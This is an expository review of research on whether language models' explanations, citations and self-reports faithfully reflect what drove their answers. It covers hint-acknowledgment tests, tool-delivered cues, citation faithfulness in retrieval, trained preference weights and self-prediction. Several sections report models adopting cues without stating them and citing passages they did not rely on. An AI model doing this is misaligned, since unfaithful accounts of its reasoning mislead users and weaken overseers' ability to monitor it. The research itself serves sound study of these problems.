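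These rates depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. In Young (2026), *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, three automatic classifiers scored the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reason is that a model can "mention" a hint in several ways. Its chain of thought might cite the professor as the reason for its answer, or the model might work out the answer alone and add that the professor agrees. A difference of a few points between models from separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one reports better than the other.

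The acknowledgment rate also depends on whether the scorer checks the reasoning or the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short summaries, and that the keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

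### Hints that arrive through tools

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each cue revealed a preference, such as the user's political leaning, that might influence the model's answer to the question. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as an email. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it.

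They also set a higher bar than a mention. The chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They combined how often answers followed the cue with how often the reasoning stated that decision:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the decision, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

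All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also followed the cue without saying so more often when it came from a tool, by 3 to 21 points. The models had not simply overlooked the cues, since each of the 11 models tested in a separate task identified the preference more than 80% of the time.

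Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source helped only some of them. The gap between tool and user cues narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models more often adopted cues in the user's message without saying so.

In some cases counted as concealing the cue's influence, the model may have matched the cue by chance and been right not to mention it. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no side without a cue. But a model can take a side on a second run for other reasons, and overall 43–58% of answers matched the cue, depending on the condition.

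Correct hints have a similar problem. If a model gets a question wrong, sees a hint with the right answer and then gets it right, it may have used the hint or solved the problem without it. Rerunning the question several times without the hint shows how often the model would have switched to the right answer anyway.

### What silence about a hint means

Most hint tests look only at cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it had any influence, would score 100%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure that avoids this. For each piece of inserted text, the tester records whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, then calculates the correlation between the two. In a made-up set of 100 insertions, the results might be:

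| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 30 | 10 |
| Did not change the answer | 15 | 45 |

The usual score is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The correlation is

(30 × 45 − 10 × 15) / √(40 × 60 × 45 × 55) ≈ 0.49

which is lower because the model also claimed 15 influences that had no effect on its answer. For a model that mentions everything, the correlation is undefined, because mentioning never varies. It still doesn't rule out guessing, since a model may be able to work out from the text which insertions would matter.

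Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short account of a model's computation has to omit something. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance reached about 0.9 at k = 16 in Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 0.5 in two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

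The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its samples on every question would have a chance of about 0.89 of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but a user normally sees one explanation, and that one would usually leave the professor out. Still, the argument identifies a real false fail, because a chain of thought that reasons about chemistry and omits the professor has not denied the professor's influence. It would be a false report if it said "The professor's view played no part."

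Explanations can be useful even if they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' explanations to other models, which had to predict how the first models would behave. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This shows that the explanations contain information about what the models' answers depend on, but not that they came from introspection.

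### Training a model to predict the effect of a deletion

Li and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to report its reliance on a hint, and whether it would do so better than another model with the same training. They added a hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B", to the end of multiple-choice questions and ran a target model with and without it. They then gave another model, the explainer, the question and the hint, and had it predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and what the answer would be without it.

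The targets were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each, the researchers trained two explainers, one from the target's own weights and one from the other target's. Each target had 12,642 training examples and 1,395 test examples. The researchers gave Llama a more strangely worded hint, the answer to a "previous, unrelated question", because they needed enough cases of both outcomes. Removing the hint changed 67% of Qwen's test answers and 37% of Llama's.

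| Target | Explainer | Both parts right | Changed or not | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen | Llama, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama | Llama, trained | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama | Qwen, trained | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama | Llama, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

The "changed or not" column gives macro-F1 scores, which weight the two outcomes equally and penalize both missed cases and false claims. An explainer that always predicted a change for Qwen would score about 40. The other two columns are percentages.

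Without training, Qwen was poor at predicting its own reliance on the hint. It predicted a change in its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the hint had determined most of its answers. It named the correct answer 96.4% of the time when the answer stayed the same, but only 10.3% of the time when it changed. Those figures are hard to reconcile with its 8.9% score for getting both parts right, since a model that usually predicts no change should score well above that on the cases that don't change. The "changed or not" score is probably a better measure of how poorly it predicted its reliance.

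After training, each target's own explainer beat the other model, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. The advantage in getting both parts right was 25.3 points for Qwen but only 7.1 for Llama. Llama's advantage over Qwen was 2.9 points on the narrower question of whether the hint mattered at all, which is closest to an attention report.

Even the large advantage for Qwen may not come from knowing how the hint affected it. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a trained copy of Qwen can work on the question and ignore the hint. The copy started with the same knowledge as Qwen and tends to make the same mistakes, while Llama has to learn those mistakes from examples. The copy therefore has information that an outsider lacks, but it gets that information by doing the task again, not by observing its own reliance on the hint.

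Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. The researchers trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3, so similarity to the target was enough to match the target's own score. The hint experiment didn't use such a close relative as an explainer, so its results can't separate the effect of similarity from that of self-knowledge.

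The explainers also described the target model as it was before training, rather than their own behavior after training, a simplification that Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompts always contained one short hint with fixed wording, so an explainer that can predict the effect of deleting "Hint: The answer is B" may be unable to identify which word mattered in a film review.

### Citations as attention reports

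Many AI systems retrieve documents, pass them to a language model and have it answer with citations. Readers usually assume that the model got each statement from the passage it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the model also relied on the passage. A citation can be correct but unfaithful if the model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree.

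One way to check whether a model used the text it cites is to delete that text and see whether the output changes. *SelfCite* (2025) uses deletion in training, rewarding a model for citing text whose removal changes the probability of its statement. However, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that deletion was a weak guide to whether an answer came from the passages or from memory.

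To find out where an answer came from, the researchers replaced a value in it, usually a date, with a false one wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages, then asked the model the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original value had used its memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

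The researchers then checked whether other methods could tell the two groups apart. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, a method that made 64 random deletions for each claim scored 0.507. Checking whether the passages supported the statement also did no better than chance. As in the bridge example, deleting a passage changes little if the model can find the same date in another passage or remember it.

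Comparing the model's output with and without passages at the point where it wrote the date worked better, with a mean AUROC of 0.79. But this comparison mainly detects whether the model already knew the date. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the date without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

Abbas and colleagues changed the date in every passage, so their method shows whether a model used the passages at all, but not whether it used the one it cited. Testing that would require changing one passage at a time.

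Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, came closer to testing the choice of passage. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then ran the model again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on one set of questions and for 2.9% to 14.8% on the other three.

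They interpret this as a model citing text with matching words instead of the source it used. That is plausible, but the four added words name the actor, so the model may have taken his name from the plot summary on the second run. In that case, the new citation would be faithful.

Their control is useful for any test that edits the input:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

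In one version of the experiment, the researchers added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited the passage somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the added words and 79–90% of the time with them. Because the addition lowered the rate, the 79–90% figure is not strong evidence of careless citation.

### Edits that leave strange text

Deleting "not" from "The plot was not good" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "plot" leaves "The was not good". If the output changes after the second deletion, the model may have relied on "plot" or may just be reacting to the broken grammar. Control deletions of equal length don't fully solve this, because they can damage the text more or less than the deletion being tested. The tester should also match the controls for how natural the remaining text is, or replace words instead of deleting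 them.

Rewriting the text in advance can make a clean edit possible. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* gives the example of a story about a man and a woman at the gym, followed by a question about who is weaker. The rewritten version calls them Person 1 and Person 2 throughout and states their genders in two separate sentences. A tester can then delete or swap those sentences without changing the rest of the story.

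Replacing a value keeps the grammar intact but can leave traces of the original. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then contain the date 2029, and a model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. Depending on the model, the original value was visible in a title or in the question in 31–95% of the cases they had attributed to memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates of answers attributed to memory.

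The replacement also has to be believable. Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when they were moved by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. A model that normally relies on a passage may stop using it if it contains an absurd date, and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model had never used the passage.

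Larger models may detect the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered date, added the one it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages, which gives a memory rate of 13.3% for that model. Excluding them would raise the rate to 20%. Neither choice is clearly right, because the model used both the passage and its memory and reported both in its answer.

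## Training known priorities into a model and asking for them

In a deletion test, the experimenter has to discover what the model relied on, and it is often something any reader would have guessed. Researchers can instead set this in advance by training a model to choose between options according to priorities drawn at random, then asking it what its priorities are. Common sense is little help in answering, because the model is as likely to have learned to dislike large condos as to like them.

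The attention report in these tests is a claim about what the model relies on in a whole kind of decision, instead of in a single text. For example, a model might report, "When I choose between condos, natural light counts most."

In a simple version of this test, Betley et al. (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models by continuing their training on a narrow set of examples that gave them a tendency, such as taking risks. The models could then describe the tendency, although no example had mentioned it. But a model that only has to say whether it is bold or cautious can be right by luck, so later studies asked for numbers.

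### Trained, used and stated weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, assigned random preferences to 100 characters. Macbeth was always choosing a condo, for instance, and Thor a refrigerator. The two options in each choice differed on the same five attributes, and for each attribute the researchers drew a weight between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher score:

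score(o) = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes in different units are comparable, and wᵢ is the character's weight for that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 such choices, 50 per character. The weights never appeared in the examples.

A model may not learn these weights exactly, so there are three sets to compare: the trained weights, which the researchers drew; the used weights, which best fit the model's new choices; and the stated weights, which the model reports.

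To estimate the used weights, Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation, and fitted a logistic regression:

P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₅d₅

Each dᵢ is the difference between options A and B on attribute i, divided by that attribute's range. The regression estimates the used weights as the values of b that make the observed choices most probable.

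For the stated weights, they showed the model a pair of options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. They told the model not to give its decision and again used separate conversations, so it had no earlier choices to draw conclusions from.

In a made-up example with only three attributes, and with the used weights rescaled to the same range, the results for Macbeth might be:

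| | Trained | Used | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 50 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Natural light | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Training taught this model to favor natural light but did not reverse its preference for large condos. Suppose condo A scores 0.9 for floor area and 0.3 for ceiling height, condo B scores 0.3 and 0.8, and both have the same light. With the target weights, A's total minus B's is −60 × 0.6 + 20 × (−0.5) = −46, so Macbeth should choose B. With the weights the model actually uses, the difference is 50 × 0.6 + 10 × (−0.5) = 25, so the model chooses A.

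The stated weights have a correlation of 0.95 with the used weights but only 0.05 with the trained ones. A tester who scored the report against the trained weights would fail it, even though the model's choices do favor large condos. Scoring against the used weights avoids this false fail but makes a false pass more likely. Most people like large condos, so the model could have stated 60 for floor area without using any information about its own choices. Training on random weights protects against such guesses only to the extent that the model has learned those weights.

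### How accurate the reports were

In the experiment, the models learned the weights well. The weights they used correlated with the trained weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights they stated correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions, before any fine-tuning, to find out how much of this accuracy came from common sense about what people want. Those answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models used, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy.

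A correlation of 0.54 is still modest: the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the used weights. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights and the regression assumes that the attributes' effects simply add up. Any resulting errors in the used weights would keep even a perfect report from scoring 1.

The wording of the question could also cause a false fail. It asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute but did not explain what a negative number meant. A model that strongly prefers quiet condos might answer 80 for noise, meaning noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80.

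### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models a second time, on 50 correct reports, one for each of 50 characters. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then repeated the process with the two halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlation between stated and used weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. This is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes, although the 0.80 is an average of separate correlations for each person.

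In this second round, the researchers deliberately had the reports give the trained weights, even though the weights the models actually used would have been more accurate. Where a model departs from its trained weights, as with floor area in the example, it has probably fallen back on common sense, so training on the used weights could have taught the models to score better by reporting what most people like.

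The models also got better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not trained. The researchers took 100 new characters facing new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and estimated the weights the models used for each character from 100 choices. After the training on reports, the correlation between the estimated and stated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

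This last result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. The models chose for Jean Valjean according to their existing ideas about him, and another model with similar ideas might guess the weights as well. Plunkett and colleagues report no such guesses for the new characters. All the decisions were also between two options with five numerical attributes, so the result gives little indication of whether the training would help a model explain how it labelled a film review.

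It is also unclear whether the second round gave the models a new ability to report their priorities or taught them how to answer the question with information they already had. For example, if they had misunderstood the negative half of the scale, 50 examples would have corrected them, and the correlation would have risen for new characters too. A tester could check this by explaining the scale in the question and measuring how much of the gain remains.

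A third possibility is that training on reports only teaches a model to imitate them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in a different task. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed from the input. The explanations in the training data were based on the model's behaviour before training, but training changed that behaviour somewhat, so some of them became outdated. A model that only imitated them would keep describing its old behaviour. In test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

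The effect depended on the training data staying roughly true. It disappeared when Guo and colleagues trained the model on explanations alone, without also training it to keep its original behaviour. In another experiment, they used random errors to control what share of the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour, and the effect appeared at 70% but not at 60%. That can't be a general threshold, because the effect survived when all the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen in only 53% of cases. Random errors may do more damage than another model's consistent errors.

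The explanations also extended to behaviour the model learned separately. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without including any explanations for those questions. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5% of the time, while a model without the nonsense training did no better than chance.

This kind of training can tie a model's reports to its own current behaviour, though how it does so is less certain. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, the resulting changes in the answer and in the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 across the places they tried, compared with 0.527 in the model trained on explanations alone. The model trained this way therefore seems to use much of the same computation for both. It may work out its answer again without the hint, as the models trained by Li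 and colleagues may have done, in which case it would have learned to use an existing ability in a new way.

### A report that bypasses the choice

Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could change how the model chooses condos and separately store a description such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". If the model later recalls that description, its report will be accurate without depending on how it chooses, which would be a false pass in the terms used here. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They also co-wrote the original study, and they count it among the experiments that causal bypassing could affect.

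*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simple example of how such an association could form. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first word would be. The model learned to name the right word, although the training included no questions about its own answers. The training may simply have made that word a likely response to any prompt containing the question. The researchers also limited the model's choices to the 50 words used in training, which would make the right word easier to name.

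Plunkett's models may have reported Macbeth's priorities rather than their own, in which case their answers were learned facts about a character. The researchers later got similar results after training models to choose for themselves. But a model can store a description of itself as easily as one of Macbeth, so these results don't rule out bypassing.

To rule it out, an experimenter has to change the model's priorities in a way that could not also change its description of them. Fine-tuning is too imprecise for this because it can alter many parts of the network at once. Morris and Plunkett consider planting a concept in the activations more promising. Training may also help. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), Tang and colleagues found that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information correlated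 with it, and that training on interventions makes this less common.

### When accurate reports appear

Researchers can also investigate bypassing by checking whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They left the original networks unchanged, added small sets of extra weights called adapters to each layer, and trained the adapters on choices alone.

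All the models learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new priorities accurately, and it did so late. In a version of that model with better training settings, the weights it used in its choices already correlated 0.82 with the trained weights at checkpoint 1,000, but the weights it stated correlated only about 0.25 with the ones it used. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model on reports. A tester who stopped at checkpoint 1,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't report its priorities.

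Even at that point, the model may have had access to the information despite its low score. When Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it answered, its reports were comparatively accurate throughout training. This result comes from a single run, and the model might have imagined a few choices in its written reasoning and inferred its answer from that text.

The two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had negative correlations between the weights they stated and the weights they used. Their reports were wrong but still contained some information, since reversing the signs would have made them somewhat accurate. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

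Next they looked for where the network stored the priorities. They removed the adapter from one layer after another to see where the choices and reports changed. This happened 5 to 6 layers earlier at checkpoint 3,000 than at checkpoint 1,000. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough, though a preference stored later could still guide the choice.

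They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, whose reports had been inaccurate when they trained adapters on all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate. The smaller adapter alone does not explain this improvement, since training only later layers gave correlations around zero or below. In Google's Gemma-4 models, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two sizes and were associated with earlier storage. In each run, however, reports either improved together with choices, without a delay, or stayed poor.

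### Comparing the two tasks from inside

If a model's reports bypass its choices, different parts of the network should matter for the two tasks. Atkinson and colleagues measured this with attribution patching, which estimates how much each component contributes to an output. They turned an adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's predictions. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two long lists of scores, D and R, and compared the lists:

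attribution similarity = (D · R) / (|D| |R|)

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated.

They made a pair of adapters for each of 32 new characters, one on top of the model from checkpoint 1,000 and the other on top of the model from checkpoint 3,000. Both groups of adapters chose well, but only the checkpoint 3,000 group reported accurately. Average similarity was 0.08 for the checkpoint 1,000 group and 0.34 for the checkpoint 3,000 group. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices depended most on layer 49 in the checkpoint 1,000 group and on layer 38 in the checkpoint 3,000 group.

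An intervention supported the same conclusion. The researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Inaccurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of that effect.

The measure can't yet show whether to believe a particular model, because scores in the two groups overlap. All the accurate adapters were also on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier, so something else that changed between the checkpoints might explain the difference in similarity. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint. Characters with higher similarity tended to have more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.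 Some accurate models with low similarity may really bypass their choices, and the researchers call such a model a "correct confabulator".

### Stored priorities and present attention

Even if a model's choices and reports use the same parts of the network, the model may not be observing its choices. Both tasks could draw on one stored fact, such as "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise". The report would then be grounded, because changing the fact would change both the choice and the report. But the model would be recalling a standing priority rather than monitoring what it is attending to now. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models in their study introspect at all. Li and colleagues group that study with work on whether models can describe features of their own outputs, as opposed to their internal mechanisms.

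In the made-up condo example, a model could recall its priorities correctly without monitoring what decided its choice. Natural light has the largest used weight, 80, but A and B have the same light, so it contributed 80 × 0 = 0 to the choice. Floor area contributed 50 × 0.6 = 30 and decided it. The report "natural light counts most" would be true of the model's priorities in general but false about this decision. The published tests can't distinguish recall from monitoring, because they average reports over several pairs of options and compare them with weights estimated from many choices.

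Asking about single decisions would be better, but a model that remembered how much weight it gives each attribute could still multiply those weights by the differences in the text. A stricter test would alter the activations during one run to change how much floor area counts, while leaving the model's stored weights alone. A model that monitors its choice should report the temporary priority, while one that recalls a description should keep reporting the usual one. The test would be convincing only if the alteration affected the report solely through its effect on the choice.

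Stored self-knowledge can be enough for a user who wants to know how a model usually chooses condos. Morris and Plunkett worry that it may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a description for every one. Procedures may also be harder to describe than priorities. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained models to solve chess puzzles, sort lists and do two other tasks without writing out any steps. The models had trouble answering when asked how they had done the tasks.

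## Could an outsider have given the same report?

Random priorities protect the condo experiments against guesswork. Most tests lack this protection, because the text itself gives clues about what the model attended to. To find out how much those clues are worth, an experimenter can show the same text to an outside observer, ask for the same report about the model, and subtract:

observer margin = accuracy of the model's report − accuracy of the observer's guess

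Nisbett and Wilson used the same idea when they compared people's explanations with strangers' guesses. The comparison works with any of the three senses of attention. Most studies of language models have applied it to related claims, such as claims about what answer a model will give, but two come close to testing reports of held content.

### What a margin of zero means

Suppose deletion tests have identified the most influential word in each of 100 film reviews. In 70 reviews it is the obvious word, such as "not" or "dreadful". In the other 30 it is something unexpected, such as the director's name. An observer who always names the obvious word is right 70 times. If the model is also right 70 times, its margin over the observer is 0, and it could have got that score by reading the reviews as an outsider would. A model that was right 85 times would have a margin of 15 points and must have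 named at least 15 of the unexpected words, since only 70 of the words are obvious.

A small margin between the model's accuracy and the observer's is hard to establish. If each is right about 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the 95% confidence interval for the margin with 100 reviews is about 13 points either way. The interval is narrower if they tend to make mistakes on the same reviews.

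The result also depends on the observer. Almost any model will seem to have self-knowledge when compared with a careless observer, so the observer should be capable and should get the same information as the model. If the model has trained on examples of its own behaviour, the observer should train on them too.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, used this design to test whether models know how they will behave. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and other models that are now old. Typically, they gave the model a list of animals to continue and asked what the second letter of its answer would be. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it only the list, in a separate conversation, and compared its prediction with what it wrote.

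Without training, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They then tested all the models on kinds of task that were not in the training.

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Observer's accuracy | Margin |
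|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

Each model was more accurate than the other at predicting itself, which would not have happened if GPT-4o were simply the better predictor. More training data did not help the observer much either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

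They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions asking GPT-4o to predict its own answers. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Guo and colleagues later found the same pattern in their models' explanations.

The models also seemed able to predict how much their answers would vary. If a model continues a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task like this, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while an observer with equivalent training had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about the alternatives. Llama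 improved less on other kinds of question.

### Is this self-knowledge or just doing the task again?

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate their own answers. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" may work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". A different model trying to predict that letter would have to simulate the first model's network, which it doesn't have.

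Singh and colleagues accept that this counts as privileged access, because an observer can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt, but they deny that it involves second-order computation. The model extracts a letter from an ordinary answer, which doesn't require it to represent its own state.

A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about the research, put the objection more bluntly, arguing that adding "suppose you were asked" to a question may do little more than rephrase it. If you split a dataset in two and fit both a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may well resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one, but that wouldn't show that linear regression introspects.

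The comparison could explain the margin, since resemblance alone can produce one. But it doesn't explain why the models were so poor at the task before training, when the hypothetical question was just as close to the original. The models evidently had to learn to connect the two questions.

Simulation might even be useful for reports about reliance. But the model would have to simulate two runs, one with the word in question and one without it, while the questions in *Looking Inward* require simulating only one.

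The method also had limits. GPT-3.5's margin was only 0.8 points. Models struggled to predict the third word of an answer, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would require simulating much more text. They could not detect biases towards certain opinions in their own answers. The training did not consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks, including tests in which copies of a model had to coordinate.

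*Me, Myself, and π* compared newer models without training them to predict themselves. The tasks included predicting a word that would appear in the model's own answer, and identifying which of five similar questions had produced a given response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on special training, but the test is weak because it compared each model with an average over other models, which is easier to beat than the best other model.

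In another task, GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when asked to solve the dilemma immediately. This comparison uses only the model's own quick answers, so it doesn't show whether an outsider could have predicted the choices as well. Asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread attention more evenly over the prompt in one late layer. Copying that attention pattern into the quick-answer run produced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers.

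### Observers that resemble the model

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could win the comparison without consulting its internal states. The way to test this is with a nearly identical observer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) ran this test on 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training.

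They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a pair of sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If a model gives "The cats sleep" a log probability of −12 and "The cats sleeps" a log probability of −17, its direct preference for the correct sentence is 5. The other method is to ask the model which sentence is better English and measure how strongly it favours "1" over "2" as its answer. The researchers averaged this over both orders of the sentences, in case a model tended to favour one of the numbers.

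If a model can access its own probabilities, its judgements should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model. But in 294 sentence pairs on which at least some models disagreed, a model's judgements matched its own preferences no better than those of a version with a different random start. The correlations were weak, never above 0.25, even within a single model. A model's judgements did match another model's preferences better when the two were more similar, but being the same model added no further benefit.

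In a second experiment, models were asked which of two words should come next, using 1,000 items from each of four sources. Two of the sources were nonsense sentences and random word sequences, which have no right answer that could make different models agree. The result was the same as in the first experiment.

The researchers suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained their models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. Both differences could matter, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Because the correlations are weak, any advantage would probably be small and could have gone unnoticed. Still, the near twins are a better control than a model from another company.

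### How hard may the observer work?

An outsider with unlimited time could learn a great deal about a model by running it thousands of times. To keep the comparison fair, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, limit the outsider's computation. By their definition, a model introspects if it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The outsider must have no special knowledge of the situation.

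Song and Lederman's team were responding to Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, which counts it as introspection when a model infers its temperature setting from a sentence it has just written. The team compares this to a case where an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, as anyone else in the room could have done.

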